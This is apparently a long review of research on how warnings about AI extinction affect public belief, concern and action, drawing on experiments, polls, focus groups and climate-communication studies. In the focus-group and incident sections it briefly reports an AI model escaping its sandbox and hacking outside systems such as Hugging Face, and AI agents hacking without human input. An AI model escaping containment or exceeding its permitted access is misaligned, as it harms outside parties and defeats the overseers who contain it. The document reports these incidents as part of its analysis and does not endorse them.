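The negative texts lowered people's belief that AI would be good for the environment by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and the positive ones raised it by 21. The negative texts also raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points. This gain is less certain than the change in belief, because Brodeur and colleagues had planned to test only for a rise, and a test for a change in either direction would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They write in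 their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but that result was not statistically significant.

People who read the negative texts said they would use AI less in future, by about 9 points. Their preferences between traditional and AI-enabled thermostats, fridges, washing machines and security cameras did not reliably change. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption", which fits the appliance results better than people's plans to use AI in general.

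It made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Readers' trust in Fox News and the Economist might still matter, because a named outlet has a reputation that an unnamed journalist lacks.

*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* reports a larger gap between opinion and behaviour. In one experiment with 993 people, some read a warning that AI could erode children's skills and others did not. Both groups initially thought AI was good for quantitative skills, but those who read the warning came to believe, on average, that unrestricted use would harm these skills in the long run. They also became more supportive of collective restrictions, yet their demand for AI tools hardly changed.

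The warning increased support for restricting AI but did not reduce demand for it, so a study that measured only one of these outcomes would have misjudged the warning's effect. Parents may not have wanted their own child to fall behind classmates who kept using AI. If so, they could consistently buy the tool and vote to restrict it. The same reasoning could apply to people who use a chatbot every day and support a pause in AI development.

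Frightening pictures may add little to the effect of words. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a text presenting AI as a Pandora's box led to less support for the technology than one presenting it as social progress. Pictures of menacing film robots did not change opinion by themselves, though pictures did alter the effects of the texts. The comparison between the two texts can't show whether the warning lowered support, the praise raised it, or both.

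### Did any of these readers disengage?

None of these studies found that warnings about AI catastrophe frightened readers away from the subject, but few of them could have detected this.

Roniger came closest to measuring disengagement. People who had read the fear article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information about AI risks and start a conversation about them in the next six months. The hope article had a similar effect. Both effects were fairly small, and people who felt more fear or more hope also reported stronger intentions. This is the opposite of disengagement, but nobody checked six months later whether the conversations had taken place.

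Hoes and Gilardi's 19 outcomes included support for a petition on responsible AI development, and signing a petition. Their main article reports neither result. It covers only capability, likelihood and impact, so its evidence against distraction is limited to people's beliefs and doesn't show whether they were willing to act.

At Harvard, 40 of the 129 people who answered the first survey did not complete the second. Some may have left early because the talk annoyed or depressed them, and others for unrelated reasons. If the missing 40 had lowered their estimates by an average of 14 points, that would have cancelled out the rise among the 89 who stayed. A drop that large seems unlikely, but a study of disengagement needs to follow the people who leave.

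Online experiments have the reverse problem, because they pay people to stay. A fairer test would show the headline in an ordinary news feed, where people could ignore it, and record whether they opened the next story about AI a week or a month later.

Some critics rely instead on comparisons between warnings. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) cites a British trial in which warnings about extinction produced less willingness to act than warnings about other AI harms. But the lowest-ranked warning can still move more people than no warning would.

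## Have warnings of AI extinction mobilised the public?

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues argued that three years of prominent warnings of AI extinction had reached many people without producing a mass movement. They thought campaigners would get further by talking about jobs and children.

All four work for organisations that try to influence public opinion or policy. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. The other two are at the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The four believe the extinction risk is real and say early warnings moved them to act, so they have no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail. But the foundation has a stake in the alternative it recommends.

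### Low salience and few searches

In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues cite various polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about humans losing control of AI. That fits poorly with their suggestion that much of the population can't engage with existential risk. Perhaps people can accept the idea but have more pressing things to worry about.

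Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement. A government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on these searches. Trippenbach and colleagues call public interest extremely low, though their chart shows it growing unevenly from a very small base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents blamed a chatbot.

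These search figures are relative. Google sets the highest point on each chart to 100, so "AI extinction" looks flatter when charted with a far more popular search term. Someone frightened by an extinction headline might search for "is AI dangerous" instead, or not search at all. The paper concedes that search data are a poor guide to lasting mobilisation, and that membership and donation figures would be better.

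The history also has no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have mobilised if the scientists had kept quiet or had spent those three years talking about jobs.

### Eighteen messages in a forced ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which themes would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

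Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. On average, each person saw each message about 3.3 times, and each message appeared roughly 3,500 times across the whole sample.

Jobs came first and children second, and weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

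Forced choices have an advantage over ratings, because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give high marks to nearly everything. But because each question has one winner and one loser, some theme has to finish last, even if all six would persuade people or all six would put them off.

The invented figures below show how many more people in every 100 would sign a petition after reading one message than after reading nothing.

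| Message about | If every message helps | If some messages do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +12 | +4 |
| Children | +11 | +3 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | +8 | 0 |
| Extinction | +3 | −5 |

If people picked the messages that moved them most, both columns would produce the same ranking, even though the extinction message backfires only in the second. Telling the two apart would require a group that read no message, which the survey lacked. The ranking is reasonable evidence that a campaigner with room for one sentence on a leaflet should write about jobs, but it doesn't support the paper's further suggestion that a movement built on catastrophic risk might be "even counterproductive".

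The ranking of the 18 messages is probably reliable, given how often each appeared. The ranking of the six themes is less reliable because each theme had only three messages. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which was about zero without it. A different set of extinction messages might likewise have scored better or worse.

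People may also misjudge what would make them act. In focus groups, they cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme could therefore be one that people find compelling but respond to by retraining rather than by taking political action.

The ranking, like the tree-planting averages, could also hide a few people who become full-time campaigners because of an extinction warning. Trippenbach and colleagues describe their own field similarly, as a small group of unusual people moved to act by warnings of mortal danger.

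### From present harms to catastrophe

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that campaigners warn of both everyday harms and extinction, in a particular order. The firm ran two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show their reaction to each part.

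The recommended script begins with problems people already recognise, including lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. It moves to a recent incident in which AI misbehaved, then to possible catastrophes, and ends with specific rules. These include government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch".

In the first round, the script cited warnings from the technology executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full extent of an incident at OpenAI became public. One of the company's models had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked outside systems, including Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

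The second script replaced the executives with this story. Most participants had not heard it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering.

This is useful evidence about how people reason, but weak evidence that the incident made the difference, because the firm also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. It also acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood science fiction. The report doesn't give the number of participants or their dial scores. It also doesn't compare the script with one that opens with catastrophe, so the effect of the order is plausible but untested.

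People in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants only those policies may not need to mention extinction. But some of the people most worried about extinction want to stop companies from building more powerful AI, which none of the six policies would do.

### The warnings of September 2026

The most widely seen warning came after Trippenbach and colleagues wrote. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X, writing that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that the company has no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic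 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within about two days. One person can view a post several times, but the warning clearly reached well beyond people who follow AI. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and a local arts reporter asked Forlini in a group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

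Forlini's main complaint is that Coxon didn't answer that question. The post proposed no law and named no project to shut down, and its main appeal was to other AI researchers. In Witte's terms, it gave ordinary readers a severe threat and almost no efficacy. Forlini predicts it will create more anxiety than change, though other people on social media soon told readers to call their legislators.

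The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and thought the result would be terrible policy. Lorenz expects frightened people to push for bad policy rather than disengage, and their efforts would count as a success in a study that measured petitions or phone calls.

Forlini also sees some value in the lack of detail, because it may help other researchers speak up without having to prove wrongdoing. If so, the post could have its effect mainly by influencing a few hundred insiders, and surveys of the public would miss most of that effect.

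### Concern before and after September

Pollsters soon asked Americans about AI again. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on September 30. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a May poll by YouGov (2026) cover earlier views on the speed of development. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about extinction from AI, and *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey from October 2025. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) gives results from 3,008 registered voters.

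| Statement | Date | Agree | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too fast | February 2026 | 63% | Pew Research Center |
| AI is advancing too fast | May 2026 | 71% | YouGov |
| AI is advancing too fast | September 2026 | 64% | Labow |
| I am concerned that AI will end the human race | April 2023 | 46% | YouGov |
| I am concerned that AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
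| AI is likely to destroy humanity | October 2025 | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | May–June 2026 | 27% | Jain |

Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast long before Coxon resigned, and the share was about the same afterwards. The three polls worded the question differently, and Pew's recorded 16% as not sure, so a change of a few points could have gone undetected, though a large jump would probably have shown up. Quinnipiac University Poll repeated a question it had asked in March and found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from before.

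The apparent rise in worry about human survival, from 46% to 73%, comes from questions that are not equivalent. It is easier to be concerned that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. Wording can also have a large effect on estimates of how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. The two surveys on this, taken about seven months apart, differ by 26 points. Some people may have taken "destroy humanity" to mean ruining society or making us less human, which they could hardly do with "extinct".

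YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a better comparison over time. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of people concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Three years of warnings evidently did not stop liberals from becoming more worried. The warnings appear to have had no effect on conservatives, although events could have raised their concern while irritation with the warnings lowered it by a similar amount.

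Democrats and Republicans now disagree about how serious the danger is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll taken September 18–21. They disagree less about what to do. Labow found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

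### Concern is not salience

Jain's poll also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

Of every 100 voters, 27 thought extinction likely, and about two of those 27 (7%) put AI in their top two issues. About four of the other 73 (5%) did the same. Both percentages are rough because they are calculated from rounded figures, but believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether people treated it as a leading political issue.

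The "don't care" in Jain's title goes too far. Voters had only two choices, and someone who expects extinction in 50 years could reasonably put this year's rent first. People also tend to name issues that politicians are arguing about, and may see no point in naming one on which neither party offers much. Labow found that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either party.

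Jain conducted this poll before the summer's incidents and the September warnings, so AI may have become more important to voters since. The autumn questions don't show whether it has, because they asked about AI directly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but people can sincerely hold that preference and still vote entirely on another issue, such as food prices.

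### What have people done?

Action is the hardest of the three to find. SmarterArticles describes a person who reads that AI may kill everyone and, within the hour, asks a chatbot to draft an email. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Continuing to use them isn't necessarily hypocrisy or denial, since one person giving up chatbots does nothing to make advanced AI safer.

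Support for government action, a more sensible measure, is very high. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When people chose between options for American AI companies, 47% wanted them to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

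None of this takes much effort. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) illustrated the AP-NORC results with a photograph of what the caption calls "a small group" of protesters outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. One photograph proves little, but a poll majority and a small protest fairly illustrate the difference between supporting a policy and working for it. Counts of calls to Congress, donations or new members before and after September 8 would be much better evidence.

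### AI before the midterm elections

Voting in the November 2026 midterm elections was one way to act on concern about AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll in late September, Democrats led 51% to 39% in the race for the House of Representatives. Independents in the poll sided with Democrats on AI, the economy and international conflicts.

AI probably contributed little to that lead. Labow found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats to do a better job on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans to. If people had chosen a party mainly on AI, the race should have looked much closer.

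Election results are weak evidence of public alarm about AI, because candidates who favour strict AI rules can win when voters like their party's views on something else. Support for those rules can then grow in Congress without the public mobilising.

### Incidents and warnings came together

Whatever concern the September polls found may not be due to Coxon and Hubinger alone, because the Hugging Face incident had come to light only weeks before. Forlini thinks the incident, along with anxiety about jobs and data centres, helps to explain why Coxon's post spread so far. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) directed readers to another story, on AI agents hacking systems without human input, so anyone who read both would have learned of the warning and the incident together.

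Incidents and warnings could also have increased each other's effect. In the invented example below, researchers randomly assign people to hear about an incident, a warning, both or neither, then count how many are worried.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 50% | 52% |
| Incident | 58% | 70% |

Concern rises by 20 points when people hear about both the warning and the incident. The warning adds 2 points for people who haven't heard about the incident and 12 for people who have, so there is no single correct answer to how much of the 20 points it caused. In September 2026, pollsters could see only something like the bottom right corner of this table, and they had to compare it with earlier polls that often used different questions.

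Trippenbach and colleagues' argument has the same problem in reverse. If people find warnings believable only after an incident, the warnings of 2023 to 2025 may have seemed to fail because no incident had yet supported them. The Engagious focus groups fit this reading. Executives' warnings left conservatives unmoved in July, but a real escape made catastrophe plausible in August. In Jain's live discussion, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI politically salient.

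### Is doom a sales pitch?

Some critics distrust the people issuing the warnings more than the warnings themselves. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction advertise how powerful AI is. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and investors need a reason to believe the technology is worth that much. By this reasoning, if AI is powerful enough to end civilisation, it must also be able to do routine office work.

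Coxon had anticipated the charge, writing "This is not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product, whether or not anyone intends it to. This is a better argument than accusing Coxon of lying. Coxon reportedly gave up Anthropic shares on leaving, which Forlini takes as a sign of good faith, and someone hoping to profit from a sales pitch would be unlikely to do that.

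Serazio's claim about effects is harder to assess. The warnings don't seem to have won over the general public, since a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Investors might respond differently, because a company that frightens the public can still look valuable to people who think it will dominate the economy. An experiment could test this by showing investors either a warning or a neutral description of the same company and asking what they would pay for its shares.

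A warning may be true even if it works as advertising. Drug companies profit when people worry about heart disease, which does kill people. But people who suspect that a warning is marketing can find it less credible, whether or not it is true. That suspicion may partly explain why conservatives in the first Engagious round were unimpressed by men who "run the companies providing this technology".

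Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI is doing now, although the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this in individual readers. After weeks of extinction headlines, the Quinnipiac University Poll still found that more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

Newport is angry for another reason in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The title presents Hubinger's reply as close to a threat, because the company issuing the warning is also building the technology. Climate scientists who warn about emissions don't usually have a financial stake in oil. This kind of anger might be useful to campaigners who want regulation, even though researchers studying reactance could count it as hostility to the messenger.

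### The case for saying it plainly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, takes the opposite view from Trippenbach and colleagues. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares gave their book a blunt warning as its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its 2024 communications strategy, the institute said it wanted to convince major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI.

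That goal explains much of the disagreement about tone. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and children will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help prevent catastrophe. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into environmental policy. They admit that the process could stop at measures such as age limits for chatbots.

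The institute expects ordinary political bargaining to make legislation too weak. It thinks politicians will pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understand that the alternative is everybody's death, including their own children's. Someone who supports regulation because they worry about jobs has no reason to insist on a worldwide halt, and might be satisfied with a retraining scheme.

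Soares also argues, in a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, that people judge how serious a danger is partly from how the speaker behaves. An expert who believes everyone may die but talks vaguely about "risks", or sounds embarrassed, gives listeners a reason to think the danger can't be that bad. Soares says officials and other influential people have often responded better to plain statements made with conviction.

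Soares's evidence is mostly personal experience, and he has reason to remember the conversations that went well. The Harvard event offers his view some support, though that audience had chosen to come. So does Roniger's fear article, which raised support for a pause the most but lost some credibility.

A campaigner who thinks extinction is likely but talks only about jobs, because that message tests better, is hiding the main reason for campaigning. If voters find out, they may feel manipulated, much as readers do when they notice that a headline was written to play on their emotions. Talking about jobs is honest for someone who cares about jobs too, as many people in this debate do.

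A warning can be blunt without claiming certainty or setting a deadline. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10% within the next decade" is blunt, and it also implies that survival is more likely. If nothing terrible has happened by 2036, that won't prove the estimate wrong, though many people who remember only "AI could kill all humans" will probably think it does.

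## How can communicators convey urgency without losing readers?

A headline about Hubinger's estimate has room for about 15 words to convey the danger and its probability, and most advice says it should also mention something people can do. Communicators' proposals for keeping readers from turning away include telling them they can help, giving them hope, reporting on solutions, and rewording headlines for people who would otherwise skip them. The evidence for all of these is weaker than the advice suggests.

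### Telling readers that they can help

Witte's model implies that a frightening story needs efficacy information, but it doesn't specify which kind. Hart and Feldman (2016), in *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*, tested three kinds. Internal efficacy is people's belief that they can take political action, such as writing to an official. External efficacy is the belief that officials would listen. Response efficacy, in this study, is the belief that the resulting policy would work.

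They randomly divided 1,426 Americans into seven groups. One group read nothing. The other six read a short news story about heatwaves, floods and other effects of climate change, with a headline and one paragraph that either encouraged or discouraged one of the three beliefs. The table shows average agreement with each belief on a scale from 1 to 7. An asterisk marks a reliable difference from the group that read nothing.

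| Belief | No story | Encouraging story | Discouraging story |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can take political action on climate change | 4.51 | 4.87* | 4.37 |
| Officials would listen | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.02* |
| Laws to cut fossil fuel use would work | 4.74 | 4.83 | 4.54 |

Only two of the six stories clearly changed the belief they were about. Readers became more confident that they could act after reading that many people can. Reading that the government responds to the public didn't change their views, while reading that it doesn't respond lowered their already low opinion of its responsiveness. A reader like Maya, who can write the letter but doubts the law would help, would probably have kept her doubts.

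People who held any of the three beliefs more strongly were more likely to say they would contact officials, protest, sign petitions, volunteer or donate. But Hart and Feldman randomly assigned the stories, not the beliefs, so the people more willing to act may already have had more faith in politics.

There is no sign that the discouraging stories backfired, although they described a severe threat and then cast doubt on the remedy. Hart and Feldman estimate that the story about unresponsive officials lowered intentions by about 0.09 points through its effect on external efficacy, but the discouraging stories' effects by other routes were positive. The estimated total effect of each of the three discouraging stories, compared with reading nothing, was an increase of 0.11 to 0.15 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. For the story that told people they could act, the estimated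 total was 0.29 points, about the smallest effect a study of this size could distinguish from zero.

Journalists rarely provide the kind of information that worked best. In an earlier analysis of American network television news, Hart and Feldman found that about a third of climate stories discussed whether action would succeed, but very few covered how viewers could take part.

Convincing people that an action matters may also not be enough to make them do it. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports an experiment in which 7,624 Americans did one of 17 short exercises or none. Thirteen exercises raised people's belief that actions such as driving less would help if many people took them, but only six raised their intentions to act. Telling people how much carbon each action saves raised this belief but did not reliably raise their intentions.

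Intentions to act rose most when people imagined themselves in a bad future that climate action could have prevented, which also left them more afraid and angrier. Imagining a good future had no reliable effect on intentions. These results count against the view that fear is the problem, but writing about an imagined future takes much more effort than reading a headline, and nobody checked whether people did what they intended.

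### Giving them hope

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) pooled 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, defined as action, intentions, policy support and seeking information. "Hopium" is a joking name for hope that works like a sedative. The paper found that the relationship between hope and engagement depends on what people are hopeful about.

| What people felt hopeful about | Correlation with engagement |
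|---|---|
| Actions they could take | 0.40 |
| A goal or solution | 0.26 |
| Climate change in general | 0.13 |
| Climate change not being a serious problem | −0.40 |

With a correlation of 0.40, about 63% of people with above-average hope would also have above-average engagement, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. That is a sizeable link, but it doesn't show that hope leads to engagement. People who already campaign may be hopeful about campaigning because they have seen it work.

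Experiments that tried to make people more hopeful had a much smaller effect on engagement, averaging 0.08 standard deviations. The average person who received a hopeful message was more engaged than about 53% of the comparison group. Results varied so much that Geiger and colleagues expect the true effect in a new setting to fall anywhere between −0.31 and 0.48.

The most common hopeful message, that society can solve the problem, had an average effect of 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. Messages about what the reader could do averaged 0.18, but only two studies tested them, and that result could also be due to chance. Training programmes and simulations had a much larger average effect, 0.49, but this comes from only two studies, both of which compared people before and after the experience without a control group.

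Hope may not be what makes the successful messages work. When Geiger and colleagues excluded one unusual study, messages that raised hope more did not raise engagement more. They suggest that a sense of efficacy might produce both hope and engagement. They also describe a Canadian experiment in which the most effective message combined efficacy with a warning of losses, even though a more cheerful version made people more hopeful. If that result holds up, a writer can offer a remedy without playing down the danger.

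### Can good news make people complacent?

In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral account of progress on emissions. Compared with the pessimistic account, the optimistic one left people less distressed, less convinced that climate change threatened them, and less motivated to help reduce emissions.

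This finding is a good reason to doubt that cheerful news motivates people. It is weaker evidence that cheerful news backfires, because the main comparison was with the pessimistic account.

*Good news about good news?* (Chiancone, Chugh and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model to explain why good news could motivate people or make them complacent. In the model, B is what success is worth to someone, c is the cost of contributing, and δ is how much their contribution raises the chance of success. Contributing makes sense if δB is greater than c.

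Suppose a flood barrier would be worth $10,000 to a homeowner, and the campaign for it asks her for $50. She should give if her $50 raises the chance of success by more than half a percentage point. If she thinks the campaign is hopeless, she expects her $50 to make no difference and keeps it. News that the campaign is doing better than she thought might convince her that her $50 would raise the chance by one point, so she gives. News that it has nearly all the money it needs could convince her that her $50 would again make no difference, because the barrier will be built without it.

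For a problem as large as climate change, one person's effect on the outcome (δ) is close to zero whether the news is good or bad. People who contribute must therefore have other motives, such as wanting to do their part or join others, and the model can't predict how good news affects those motives.

Chiancone and colleagues also ran an experiment on 2,001 Americans. They first gave everyone a quiz, which showed how little people knew about recent progress. 92% underestimated how far the cost of building large solar plants had fallen (about 80% in ten years). They then told randomly chosen participants the correct answers to up to three questions. The good news had no detectable effect on worry, efficacy, support for climate policy, willingness to pay higher taxes or donations from a possible $100 prize.

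This is reassuring for journalists who want to report progress, since the study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting quite small effects. But the facts didn't make people more optimistic that the world would cut emissions enough, so the experiment can't show what happens when they do, which is when complacency would be most likely.

Smaller studies have produced conflicting results on whether optimism helps. Reynolds (2020), in *Climate change appeals may be more effective when they're pessimistic*, describes research by Brandi Morris and colleagues suggesting that a pessimistic ending can engage people more than an optimistic one. MacKinnon, Davis and Arnocky (2022), in *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior*, reached roughly the opposite conclusion in a study of 140 people. Their optimistic article made readers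 more optimistic than their pessimistic one, and more optimistic people were more likely to give their earnings to a wildlife charity. But only 17 people donated, and the study had no neutral article for comparison.

The word "pessimistic" covers very different messages in this research. Hornsey and Fielding used an account of emissions failing to fall, which is a reason to try harder, whereas MacKinnon and colleagues used an article claiming that nothing could stop the damage, which is a reason to give up. Headline writers can report bad news about emissions without implying that the damage is unstoppable.

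### Reporting on solutions

Solutions journalism covers credible responses to a problem as well as the problem itself. In an early test by the Engaging News Project, 755 Americans read articles about childhood trauma, homelessness or poverty. Some versions described only the problem, while others added a section on a possible response. The results suggested that the added section made readers feel better informed and more able to help. But those readers had also read a longer article, which could explain at least why they felt better informed.

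Climate experiments have used similar designs. Troy's *How solutions journalism can transform climate change reporting and inspire action* reports that people who read a story about solar power became more confident that it could work and that people could support it together. This is a better result for response efficacy than Hart and Feldman's, perhaps because a working technology is easier to believe in than a law that hasn't passed. The University of Maryland's *New Student Research on How News Affects Support for Climate Adaptation* describes an experiment on 348 students that linked solutions stories to a greater sense of control, which was in turn linked to support for collective action.

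In *A New Journalism for a New Climate* (Thier, 2023), 368 participants read stories about wildfires or food waste that described a government solution, a business solution or only the problem. A control group read something unrelated. Compared with the problem-only stories, the solutions stories made people feel better and trust the media more.

Stories about solutions also raised support for climate policy indirectly, but only for wildfires. Thier found no evidence that they did this by increasing efficacy, the explanation advocates usually give. Readers of the wildfire solutions stories saw the threat as greater, and people who saw a greater threat were more supportive of policy. Describing a remedy therefore doesn't necessarily make a danger seem smaller, perhaps because reading that a town spends money on fire protection makes the fire seem more real.

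The choice of solution also matters. In Thier's experiment, the stories' effect on support for policy depended on people's politics, which is consistent with the idea that people resist acknowledging a problem when they dislike its proposed solution. Only about 50 people saw each version, so these results need to be replicated in a larger study.

The field is young, and McIntyre and Lough (2023), in *Evaluating the effects of solutions and constructive journalism*, found only 22 experiments to review. *The effects of constructive journalism*, which covers a broader category that includes solutions journalism, calls the research inconsistent, mainly because researchers define constructive journalism vaguely and have little theory to guide them. Even less research addresses editors' worry that solutions don't attract readers. According to Constructive Institute's *Constructive Journalism Works*,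 the only study of the question found that people were as willing to click on constructive headlines as on conventional ones. The institute promotes constructive journalism, but concedes that one study is too few to draw conclusions from.

### Rewriting headlines for sceptics

These approaches mostly help people who have already started reading. Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025), in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, tried to reach people who avoid climate news. They had a language model, Llama 3, rewrite headlines to be true to the article without contradicting the views of someone who thinks climate change isn't happening.

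About 2,000 Americans then saw a simulated social media feed with 11 climate headlines, either all original or all rewritten, and nine on other science topics. They voted each headline up or down, bookmarked at least ten to read later, and read one of the climate articles they had bookmarked.

Rewriting the climate headlines raised the share that the 469 sceptics voted up by 11 percentage points. Bookmarks rose by about seven points, which could have been due to chance in a group of that size. The rewriting had no reliable effect on people who accepted that humans cause climate change, so an outlet might be able to use such headlines without losing its usual readers.

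Headlines gained most when sceptics in a separate test expected to agree with the rewritten version more, or regret reading it less, than the original. Changes in the emotions they expected to feel were not clearly related to the gains. With only 28 headlines, a modest relationship could have gone undetected, but the pattern suggests that these readers avoid climate news more because they expect to disagree with it than because it frightens them. Removing alarming words but keeping the political signals may therefore achieve little.

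Reading an article moved people's beliefs towards the scientific consensus by 0.8 to 2.7 points out of 100, whichever headline they had seen. The headline helps by getting more people to read. If a rewritten headline gets seven more out of 100 sceptics to read the article, and each of those seven moves by 2.7 points, the average belief of the 100 rises by about 0.2 points. Headlines would have to reach people repeatedly to have much effect, and nobody has tested whether they would keep working.

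### When does tailoring become manipulation?

One original headline in the experiment reported that some species of the "tree of life" were "just decades from extinction". The rewritten version was "Ancient 'tree of life' finally has its origins traced". Both are true, but people who read only the second won't learn that any of the species are in danger.

Another original said that climate science is sound and that a satellite timelapse does not disprove sea level rise. The model rewrote this as "Experts say satellite images alone cannot detect sea level rise". A sceptic could easily read that as support for the view the article was correcting. Most people who see a headline never open the article, so the misleading impression could reach far more people than the correction.

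The model had rated every rewritten headline "not misleading", but a professional fact-checker hired by Bago and colleagues rejected 19 of the 47 that had passed an earlier test on sceptics. A newsroom that automated the process without such a check would publish many headlines that fell below the researchers' standard for accuracy.

Bago and colleagues also found some evidence that sceptics who chose an article because of a rewritten headline regretted the choice more. The researchers think this may be because the rewritten headlines led sceptics to bookmark more negative or alarmist articles than they otherwise would have. The researchers found no loss of trust in the articles, but warn that people could feel manipulated if they learned that an outlet had singled them out as sceptics.

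One reasonable test is whether the outlet would show readers both headlines and explain its choice. "Birds may hold the key to predicting turbulent skies" passes easily, even though the original also mentioned that climate change is making turbulence worse. The satellite headline probably fails. Alarming headlines should face the same test. "Humanity Faces Doom" would be hard to defend to a reader who knew the estimate was 10%.

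### The case against softening

When a danger is serious and imminent, people most need to know how severe it is. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a deadly hurricane will hit a town tomorrow. The headline "Windy weather possible" might upset fewer people than "Deadly hurricane could hit tomorrow", but a family that stayed home because of it would have good reason to feel deceived. A gentler headline can leave readers worse off even if it gets more clicks.

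In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) makes the related argument that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed warnings of extinction as fearmongering.

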